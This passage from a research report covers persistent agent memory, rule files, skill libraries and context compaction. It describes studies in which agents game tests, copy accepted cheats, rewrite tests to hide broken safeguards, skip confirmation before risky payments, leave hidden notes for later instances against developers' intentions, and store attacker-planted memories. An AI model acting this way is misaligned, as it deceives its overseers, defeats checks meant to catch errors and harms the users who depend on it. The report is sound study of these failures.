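Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays suggest that such checks can work where written advice does not. One check compared the number of skills stated in the documentation with the number on disk. The agent left some counts out of date in all three runs without the check. When the check was in place, the repository rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the wrong lines, and the agent fixed them in both runs it completed. A written rule about estimating how long tasks take made no difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with or without the rule. There were very few runs, but a plausible explanation is that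 an agent can overlook advice more easily than a rejected change.

Code also applies its author's mistakes reliably. One script meant to block dangerous commands blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted such a command, and it missed an actual dangerous command when an extra option came first. Another script copied changes between machines so that agents would not edit old versions, but it ran while they were working and sometimes caused conflicts in their files.

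### Finished work as precedent

Later agents can also treat finished code as an example of what is acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's plan in advance. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong expected answer for that test.

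In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Other agents could open a file of code that teammates had submitted earlier, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's, 72 of 84 agents still copied it.

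An accepted cheat could influence later agents by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so permission makes a difference. But 68 percent is still far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Catching a cheat may therefore not be enough if the code stays where later agents can read it. (Vaid did not test whether removing it would help.)

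The habit of cheating passed to new agents less easily than the code did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a different problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32 percent if it had not. This is reassuring about ordinary notes, but an agent writing progress notes for an unfinished task might also pass on the cheating code.

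Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94 percent figure shows that a single accepted file can change the behavior of a model whose weights and instructions stay the same. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

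### Notes addressed to later instances

An agent in Vaid's study could affect its successors without intending to, but agents can also write to later instances of themselves on purpose. Some developers encourage this. The coding agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) were told that their workspace files were "yours to evolve" and would persist across sessions. The harness added the agents' persona and memory files to the system prompt in each session.

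Such notes become a safety concern when an agent uses them to undermine its developers' intentions. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, says that outside testers at Apollo Research found that an early version sometimes left hidden notes for future instances of itself for this purpose.

A later instance is much more likely to read a line in a rule file than a note hidden in an ordinary folder, but people can also find the line more easily because they know which files the harness loads.

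## Memory stores

A memory store collects what an agent learns as it works, such as a customer's new address or the cause of last week's outage, while a rule file usually holds instructions for everyone working on a project. Agents or background software write most of the entries in a memory store, and often nobody reviews them before a later session uses them.

### What gets written, and who decides

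In some products, the working agent decides what to save. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder in which Claude can create, edit, rename and delete files. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic automatically adds instructions for Claude to look in this folder before doing anything else and to write down its progress, because the context window might reset at any moment. An agent answering a support ticket might open a file on refund policies from an earlier session and apply them to a new customer. The developer's own software stores the files, and the developer decides when they expire.

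ChatGPT can save details whether or not the user asks it to, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A newer version of its memory continually updates a broader summary of the user's context. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that a background process called "dreaming" selects material from past chats. In OpenAI's tests, factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent after the 2026 upgrade. Users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may omit some details.

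A memory can also affect other people's sessions. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a product for shared chat channels. Each memory belongs to a channel, and the whole workspace shares memories from public channels. A remark by one employee can therefore affect how the agent answers a colleague.

Researchers have paid less attention to checking entries before agents rely on them than to writing or retrieving them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, and 87 with validating it.

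### How entries are merged and retrieved

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory software such as the open-source mem0 stores and retrieves memories. When new messages arrive, the software retrieves related memories and gives them to a language model along with the messages. The model then writes new facts, revises old ones or summarizes the session. The software converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Later searches return the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request. Because the model reads old memories while writing new ones, an error in one entry can spread to others.

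Merging matters most when a fact changes. Suppose a customer gives one address in March and another in May. A store that keeps every entry may return both addresses without showing which is newer. Overwriting the March address avoids this problem.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured this difference using series of four to six sessions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. An early session established a fact, such as an agreed refund, and a later one required the agent to use it without being told again. An automated check confirmed that the agent could find the fact only in memory. In the first study, agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks, while agents with memory succeeded 55 to 100 percent of the time on the simplest version.

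The stores differed more when the fact changed partway through. Across three models, success ranged from 30 to 95 percent with similarity search and from 80 to 100 percent when a model rewrote a summary after each session. A store of structured facts that overwrote old values scored 70 to 100 percent. In the first study, the fact store did worse when combined with similarity search, because the search brought back old values. In a smaller test with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, similarity search scored 75 percent, while the summary and the fact store each scored 100 percent.

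Supplying the full transcripts of earlier sessions also cost 2.7 times as much per customer-support session as using no memory. Across domains, the most economical store gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per extra dollar as full transcripts did. All of these costs were around a tenth of a cent per session, so reliability would matter more to most companies.

A later session can also benefit from an earlier session's actions without remembering anything. In early trials, some agents paid a refund during a session in which they should only have agreed on the amount. The later session then passed its test without doing anything, because the customer already had the money. Mishra and Mishra therefore counted a success only if the required change happened during the session they were testing. Otherwise, a test could credit the memory store with changes that an earlier agent had already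 made.

### From a stored fact to an action

Agents don't always use the right fact when they retrieve it. Similarity search returned the latest value of a changed fact in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the right refund and then declined to pay it, because its only evidence for the amount was its own earlier confirmations. That may be sensible caution, since a customer could have talked the agent into a larger refund in an earlier session.

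Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, therefore distinguish the value a store retains from the value a particular agent gets out of it. They measure both by the loss that the memory avoids:

retained value = R\*(∅) − R\*(M)

realized value = R(π, ∅) − R(π, M)

Here R\* is the lowest expected loss that any allowed way of using the information could achieve, with no memory (∅) or with memory M. R(π, M) is the expected loss of the actual agent π.

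In the paper's example, an agent must judge whether two projects are ready and whether to release a joint product that needs both. Each project is ready with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A wrong judgment adds 1/4 to the loss for either project and 1/2 for the release. Without memory, the agent's lowest possible expected loss is 3/8. A memory that records only the first project's status can reduce this to 1/4, so its value is 1/8. But an agent that marks everything as not ready unless it knows both statuses still has an expected loss of 3/8, so it gets no value from the memory.

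Like the notes discussed earlier, a memory guides a later agent's search. If it records a permission, the agent may proceed without a check that would have stopped a mistake.

### The Memory Trap

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) studied how memories from harmless sessions can cause harm later, using five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, a model completed a scripted session and wrote a note about it. The researchers then started a fresh session with a different task and supplied the note, the raw transcript of the first session, or nothing. They chose later tasks that the memory should not have affected.

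The first experiments used 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. In the fresh session, the agent was given one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in coding or everyday life. In 200 of them, the agent should have consulted the user before acting. In the other 100, it could have found the problem by running an optional check.

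After one coding chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." When it later received a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account, it applied the configuration without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it. Across the 300 tasks, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1 percent to 66–81 percent for Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of task, and to 35–58 percent for Opus 4.7. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding tasks, even though every note came from a coding chore.

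Other notes changed how models judged a user's work. After users asked for kindness at a painful time, Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's weaker poem over a better one 55 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. After users complained that soft feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent.

For the cheating experiments, each agent first worked through ten sessions in which the code was correct but an old test still expected its former behavior, so the agent rightly updated the test. Liang and colleagues then used 50 new cases in which the test was correct and the code, a safeguard such as an access check, was broken. The agent could not edit the code, so it should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem.

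One broken check gave unknown users administrator rights. With notes, the Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 without memory. In 30 of those 33 runs, the models rewrote the test to require that unknown users be able to delete things. The notes had therefore led to a second artifact, a test that would fail if a later agent repaired the code.

The same kind of note increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Opus 4.8's cheating rate over 348 tasks rose from 29 to 74 percent. Part of this increase arose because runs that reached a limit of 300 messages counted as not cheating. Among finished runs, the rate rose from 60 to 95 percent.

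The table gives results for the Claude models in percent. The two middle columns list the rates with no memory, with the transcript and with the note.

| Model | Acts without consulting the user (200 tasks) | Hides a broken safeguard | Increase in ImpossibleBench cheating with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 / 33 / 80 | 11 / 45 / 78 | 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 / 11 / 39 | 3 / 1 / 82 | 16 points |
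| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 / 17 / 54 | 12 / 9 / 77 | 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 / 16 / 16 | 5 / 1 / 41 | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 1 point |

GPT-5.6 hid broken safeguards in 96 percent of runs with notes and 36 percent of runs without them. It finished too few ImpossibleBench runs to allow a comparison.

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, was the least affected, so the problem does not necessarily get worse with capability. But its cheating rate rose from 22 to 34 percent among finished ImpossibleBench runs. Some of the figures are uncertain. Opus 4.8 hid 41 percent of defects after ten repair sessions but 18 percent after fifteen, and each figure comes from only six notes. Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to expose this failure, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

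### Errors in writing and errors in applying

A memory can mislead if the agent writes or applies it too broadly. Liang and colleagues define a writing error as recording a memory that covers situations in which the original session doesn't justify the behavior, as when "no need to check with me" about one file becomes a rule about all actions. They define an application error as acting on a memory in a situation it doesn't cover.

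Agents often made errors when writing notes to memory. Judges rated 93 percent of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. In a variant of the experiment, the user asked for speed on one chore, and only 32 of 575 notes tied that priority to the chore.

Transcripts help separate the errors because they record exactly what happened, so any harm they cause must come from how the agent applies them. Hiding broken safeguards seems to depend largely on the note, since transcripts made it more common only for Sonnet 4.6. Skipping confirmation involves both errors. Transcripts alone made it more common for every Claude model, and they often did as much harm as notes on tasks where the agent applied a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions.

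Wording notes more carefully would probably help, but not enough. Notes that judges considered fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15 percent of its permission notes, while the Claude models did so in 69 to 94 percent, yet GPT-5.6's notes still increased unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues suggest that harnesses also ask the user before acting irreversibly on a remembered preference, but have not tested this.

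### Misleading memories and selection

Outsiders can also get text into a memory store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document could make an assistant that reads it store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8 percent of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence its actions. When a later session retrieved a planted memory, the assistant took the action the attacker intended in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model, even though the document was no longer present.

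*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a store already contains misleading entries. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, received a mix of correct and misleading memories. A misleading entry might describe coffee relieving a headache without mentioning any risks. The benchmark has 108 question-answering cases, on topics such as health and finance, and 83 cases that require tools. Each model handled three rounds of related requests, and the system added the model's response to the store after each round. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized careful responses.

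In the first round, the models behaved unsafely about three-quarters of the time in both conditions. By the third, the average rate of unsafe behavior was 80.1 percent without the biased feedback and 87.8 percent with it.

The misleading memories clearly affected answers to questions. In the third round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 55 percent of cases with memory and 21 percent without it. A tool for correcting memories, together with web search, reduced the rate with memory to 14 percent. The evidence is weaker for tasks that required tools. On those tasks, the two models that Xie and colleagues also tested without memory did about as badly without it as with it, and still got worse from round to round, so something other than memory may explain most of the failures.

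Xie and colleagues describe the feedback as selection pressure, but their system kept every entry, so no memory had to succeed in order to survive. Selection begins when results decide which memories stay or which ones a search ranks first. If a company kept only memories from highly rated sessions, for instance, the refund memories in Shao and colleagues' example would tend to outlast the others, and the store would carry optimization forward. (Shao and colleagues also found that an agent refused fewer harmful requests after accumulating strategies from past tasks.)

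Routine cleanup can also affect which memories survive, as with the unused scripts described earlier. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. A wrong file could therefore last for years because agents keep opening it for its useful-sounding name, while a correct warning about a rare fault is deleted because they seldom need it.

### What deletion misses

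ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting one leaves the other in place. OpenAI advises users who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete both and to remove the information from files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which makes a stored memory less prominent or less detailed, from deleting, which changes what remains stored or recoverable.

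Deleting a record often leaves copies of its information elsewhere. Suppose Alice tells an agent her new door code. The agent includes it in a summary of the day, and a week later uses that summary to write her profile. If Alice deletes her message, the summary and the profile still contain the code. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting only the original record was no better than deleting nothing at removing the information from the summary. Rewriting the summary from text without that information, deleting the summary, and replacing it with a marker all worked.

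Ameur and colleagues tested whether copies of deleted secrets remained in memories that a language model had written from ten long conversations. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Encrypting each entry separately and destroying the deleted entry's key still left 67 recoverable, because the copies in other entries had their own keys. They then made each memory's key depend on the keys of everything the model had seen while writing it. With this method, destroying a message's key also makes any summary or profile written from it unreadable, including copies in backups, and the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

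This method also destroys memories that merely drew on the same text. If a model had *f* messages in its input when it wrote a memory, and users delete a random fraction *p* of all messages, the memory survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. When users delete 1 percent of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one based on a hundred has a 37 percent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 percent erased 3.8 percent of memories written from four messages at a time and 73 percent of those written from whole sessions. An agent can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages, but this requires more model calls.

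A secret can sometimes be inferred after every copy is deleted, because other records may imply it. A contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a note about a dinner might name the owner's spouse. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed 456 invented secrets in long conversations, then deleted the messages that stated them and everything derived from those messages. Models given the remaining related records could still identify 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. They did much worse when they had to find the records through the system's normal search, so an assistant can appear to have forgotten something that can still be inferred from its store. Deleting ten more messages, which a language model helped choose, left 39 to 76 percent of the secrets recoverable.

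A note's influence on an agent's behavior might survive deletion in the same way. If a user deleted the note about skipping confirmation, a later agent could infer the preference again from old transcripts in which the user complained about being asked to confirm.

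## Libraries of skills and tools that agents write for reuse

A memory might record that a customer is owed a refund, while a skill contains instructions or a program that a later agent can use to issue one. Agents can build up a library of skills they write themselves. If software tests the skills and keeps the ones that work, the library can improve from session to session, even though each agent is only trying to finish its own task.

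### How a solved task becomes a skill

Suppose an agent works out how to turn a supplier's PDF invoices into a spreadsheet. It writes down the steps that worked, leaves out the details of that day's invoices, and tests the procedure on another invoice. If the test succeeds, it stores the procedure with a short description. When a later agent receives a similar task, the harness finds the description and supplies the procedure. If the supplier changes its invoices and the procedure stops working, an agent can revise it or delete it.

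The loop of writing, testing and storing programs for reuse goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a series of tasks and wrote a program for each one. Software ran the program in the game and returned any errors so that GPT-4 could fix them. A second GPT-4 agent then judged whether the program had completed the task. If it had, the system stored the program under an embedding of its description. After four failed rounds of fixes, the system moved on to another task. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs with the most relevant descriptions. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making a shovel could use one for gathering stone.

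To test the library, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved the agent to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, all 12 attempts succeeded, and the average for each task was 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without it, 11 succeeded, and the averages were 26 to 36 rounds. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with it and none without it. The samples are small, but they show that one agent's stored programs can be useful to another.

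Removing the second agent's check cut the number of different items that Voyager found by 73 percent. The second agent sometimes missed a success, such as when it failed to recognize that an agent holding spider string had beaten a spider.

### Skill folders

In 2025 and 2026, many products adopted a common format for skills. Each skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file that contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* points out that a user can install many skills without filling the context window, because a session starts with only their names and descriptions. The description therefore largely determines whether an agent opens a skill, and an excellent procedure described as "useful helper" might never be used.

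*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about 2 million skills in public collections in spring 2026, up from 37,000 in January. The count includes some duplicates, because the same skill can appear in several collections. The skills scored an average of 6.2 on a 12-point quality scale.

### Whether agent-written skills help

SkillsBench also provides the most direct comparison between skills written by people and skills written by agents. Its 87 tasks cover areas such as finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task comes with skills that people selected and checked, and an automatic test of the result. Li and colleagues gave every task to 18 pairings of model and harness, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every pairing improved.

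That gain probably overstates what an ordinary skill achieves. The benchmark's skills are well above average in quality, and reviewers rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference.

For three of the pairings, the agent also wrote its own skills in one session, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills. The table gives the pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills people selected |
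|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agent-written skills made results worse in all three cases. But the instructions told agents to write a skill without solving the task, which is the first step of the loop. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can write down useful expertise in advance, which is harder than recording something that has just worked.

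The quality of the skills explains only part of the decline. Li and colleagues examined a dozen of the runs and found that in most of them the agent never opened the generated skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. Other skills did harm because the agent trusted them. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and in two runs the agent followed it and submitted a mass about 1,000 times too small or too large for the test. The benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success was a skill that listed everything the test would check, so it would be of little use on another task.

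The decline was much smaller on an earlier version of the benchmark, where agent-written skills lowered pass rates by 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Skills work better when agents extract them from successful work. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tests a product from the software company Zep that writes skills only from runs that passed an independent check. Pass rates rose with these skills in all 26 comparisons. In each comparison on one benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, agents with skills passed 73 to 94 tasks that they had failed without them, and failed 14 to 32 that they had passed. Three cheaper models passed more tasks on this benchmark at their lowest effort setting with skills than at their highest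 without them.

Some of that gain comes from solving the same task twice, since it was largest where a skill drew on an earlier success at the same task. But there was also evidence of transfer in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where skills from a small model's own practice games raised its success rate in new rooms by 32.6 points. This is encouraging, although the company was evaluating its own product.

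Agents can also write skills from recordings of people doing tasks, so a skill may be partly a person's work and partly an agent's. In *Work2Skill* (2026), such skills raised success rates by 6 to 9 percentage points on 64 tasks that differed from the recorded ones in details such as a flight's destination.

### When practice makes a skill worse

A skill that an agent keeps revising can become too closely fitted to the agent's practice tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested this with one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They compared five methods that repeatedly revise a skill with one that writes it once, using six benchmarks. For each of the 36 pairings of method and benchmark, they measured how much the skill helped on the practice tasks and on new tasks of the same type.

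In 21 cases, the skill improved results on the practice tasks. The whole gain carried over to new tasks in 5 of these cases, part of it in 13 and none in 3. Of all 36 scores on new tasks, 10 were lower than with no skill. Each benchmark had 17 to 40 new tasks, so small differences may be due to chance.

For example, one skill told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. After a failed practice task, the method changed this to always creating one. The practice score rose by 5 points, but the score on new tasks fell by 5. The memory notes that Liang and colleagues studied had a similar fault, because agents turned remarks about one chore into general rules.

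A language model that judged finished skills agreed with the tests about which of two skills was better in 108 of 126 pairs, but it was bad at predicting the effect of a single edit by reading it. Piao and colleagues conclude that a system should run each edited skill before keeping the edit.

One system discards every skill after use. It keeps only a general guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for each task. It beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, though it also checked its work and could retry once, which the other methods could not. The guide still carried improvements from one session to the next, because the system kept an edit to it only if the edit fixed more than twice as many tasks as it broke.

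### Libraries that agents barely use

A large library helps only if agents find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 tasks from SkillsBench under increasingly realistic conditions. At first, agents had instructions to load the right skills. Later, they had to decide for themselves whether to load them, pick them out from irrelevant ones, or search a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially even when the right skills were available.

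Some systems that seemed to build useful libraries hardly reused them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE, which writes functions for solving mathematics problems, and LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas, or intermediate results, for later proofs. Neither directly reused what it had learned. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) suggests that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

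Building a library also uses computing power that could go toward more attempts at the task. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found that, in some cases, sampling more answers from a model can match or beat building a toolbox. These studies are old for this field, and the results from Zep suggest that newer systems reuse more. Still, a higher score doesn't show that a library caused the improvement, so an evaluator has to check whether later sessions used it.

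### Ten procedures and a bad score

When a library does keep skills based on their results, those results depend on what the system measures. Suppose a company has ten stored procedures for handling support tickets. Nine investigate the fault and close 60 percent of tickets within a day, leaving all of those customers with a working product. The tenth immediately sends a polite message and marks the ticket as closed. It closes 90 percent within a day but solves only 10 percent of the problems.

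The company gives a procedure one point for each ticket closed within a day. In the first month, each procedure handles a tenth of the tickets. After that, the software assigns each month's tickets in proportion to the points each procedure earned the month before.

A procedure's points equal the number of tickets it handled times its success rate. So each month, the shortcut's use grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 relative to each of the others. After *t* rounds of selection, its share of all tickets is

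share = 1.5^t / (9 + 1.5^t)

| Rounds of selection | Tickets handled by the shortcut | Tickets closed within a day | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | 55% |
| 4 | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| 8 | 74% | 82% | 23% |
| 12 | 94% | 88% | 13% |

The company's chart improves every month while its service collapses. If the company had awarded points for solved problems instead, the same rule would have cut the shortcut's share from 10 percent to under 2 percent after one round.

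The library in this example would change in the same way even if no agent had a goal beyond its current ticket and training had rewarded only results within a single ticket, because the scores and the assignment rule carry effects from one month to the next. The agent that wrote the shortcut may only have been trying to close one ticket quickly, and later agents just follow the procedure they receive.

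Skill libraries are the clearest case of optimization across sessions without a long-term goal, because several skill systems deliberately propose a change, test it and keep it if the results are good. This process is a concrete version of the update rule that Shao and colleagues describe. By contrast, people often leave old lines in rule files because they have forgotten why the lines are there, and many memory stores keep everything.

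Voyager is a slightly less pure example because its instructions to GPT-4 called for reusable code: "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." But GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout, and it could follow that instruction without caring about future tasks.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates skills and revises them during use. Its cleanup software selects skills by how recently agents used them rather than by their results. In one version, Nous Research set it to mark a skill as stale after 30 days without use and archive it after 90. A model can also review the library and merge overlapping skills, but Nous Research leaves this off by default because of its cost and the broad changes it makes. As with memory files, cleanup based on disuse can remove a correct procedure that agents rarely need, but users can pin a skill to protect it.

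### Experiments on misevolution

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended, harmful results. Their experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

In the best-known result, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a benchmark of real software bugs for three rounds and condensed its experience into general strategies. When researchers then asked it to write malicious code, it refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4 percent with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The procedure was not designed to weaken its refusals. However, the comparison was with an agent that had no strategies, so any long passage of coding advice might have had some of the same effect.

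In another experiment, researchers gave agents records of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned, across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, an agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a highly rated but harmful action in more than 60 percent of cases, and none of the models did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records to contain a tempting shortcut, so the rate doesn't show how often agents would develop one themselves.

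They did see one develop in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Its safety then dropped sharply.

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive with a file path designed to overwrite something outside the folder. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

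Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 56 to 76 percent of cases, averaging 65.5 percent. The paper's introduction gives the figure as over 76 percent, but in the detailed results only GPT-4o reached 76. Sometimes the saved tool had a flaw, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check when using it. One agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient.

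Agents were even worse at rejecting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models rejected only 7 percent of them. When asked to assess each project's safety first, that model rejected 69 percent.

Changes to an agent's workflow also had side effects. Over 20 rounds, software optimized the steps that an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B used for ordinary coding problems. The selected workflow had the agent write three answers and combine them. When the request was for malicious code, the combining step could favor the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous. The refusal rate for these requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent.

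Models scored lower on safety tests after training on problems they had made up, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one of these models, extra safety training only partly reversed the decline.

### Repeat tests in 2026

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiments on past ratings and saved tools, using 11 mostly newer models. The two teams overlap and work at the same laboratory, so this wasn't an independent replication.

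The records of past ratings still had a strong effect. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models behaved unsafely at least 90 percent of the time when they had the records, and almost never when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in all 40 cases. Agents reused their own tools unsafely in 24 to 56 percent of cases, somewhat less often than in the 2025 tests. They adopted malicious software projects in 82 to 95 percent of cases.

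Both teams tried adding warnings to the prompt. In the earlier experiments, telling the coding agent to treat its strategies only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. In the later ones, the results depended heavily on the model and the task. A warning about outside code cut Gemini 3 Pro's adoption of malicious projects from 95 to 3 percent but made no difference to a smaller model from ByteDance. After a warning about its records, GPT-5.2 stopped behaving unsafely in the sales cases but still behaved unsafely in every customer-service case.

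In one experiment, an agent's changes to itself seemed to make it safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, while able to edit their core instructions. They gave one agent's edited instructions to four models and tried to manipulate the models with 30 malicious web pages. The attacks' success rate fell for every model, from 53 to 33 percent for the most vulnerable one. A likely reason is that 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. Agents on a forum that mostly praised speed might have written very different instructions.

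## Training agents to write handoffs for their next context window

A skill library can improve while the model that writes the skills stays the same, but developers can also train the model itself to write text that helps a later reader. Several developers now train models this way on the summary an agent writes when its context window fills up. This training pushes a model to look further ahead, because the summary is useful only after the current window is gone.

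### Compaction and progress notes

Suppose an agent is rewriting a payroll program. After a few hours, its context holds the user's request, the files it has opened and hundreds of test results. Harnesses usually compact this history into a summary when the window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In its new window, the agent might read in the summary that overtime pay is finished, that the holiday-pay test still fails, and that changing the date format did not help. Anything else it needs from the earlier work has to come from files.

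Progress notes serve the same purpose in a file. Addy Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a loop in which software picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and any saved notes, and runs the agent. The software then tests the work, adds the outcome to progress.txt, updates the list and starts again. Anthropic has used a similar design, in which one agent turns a product description into a task list and another builds one feature at a time, leaving files for the next session.

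A compaction summary usually has one reader, and the next compaction replaces it. A progress file lasts until someone deletes it, so an agent working on a different task may read it too. Anthropic's teaching material similarly describes compaction as continuing a single conversation and written memory as carrying details into others.

The quality of a summary can decide whether a task succeeds. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one model work on a set of software bugs and varied which of three models wrote its summaries. It fixed 49.0 percent of the bugs with the worst summarizer and 55.5 percent with the best. A summary can also mislead an agent about its progress. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found problems even when agents could look up the lost facts again. At moderate context sizes, deleting the oldest text remained competitive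 with summarizing it.

### How CompactionRL rewards a summary

CompactionRL, published in July 2026, trains one model both to do a task and to summarize it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the outputs behind good scores more likely. Lengths below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A training attempt goes as follows:

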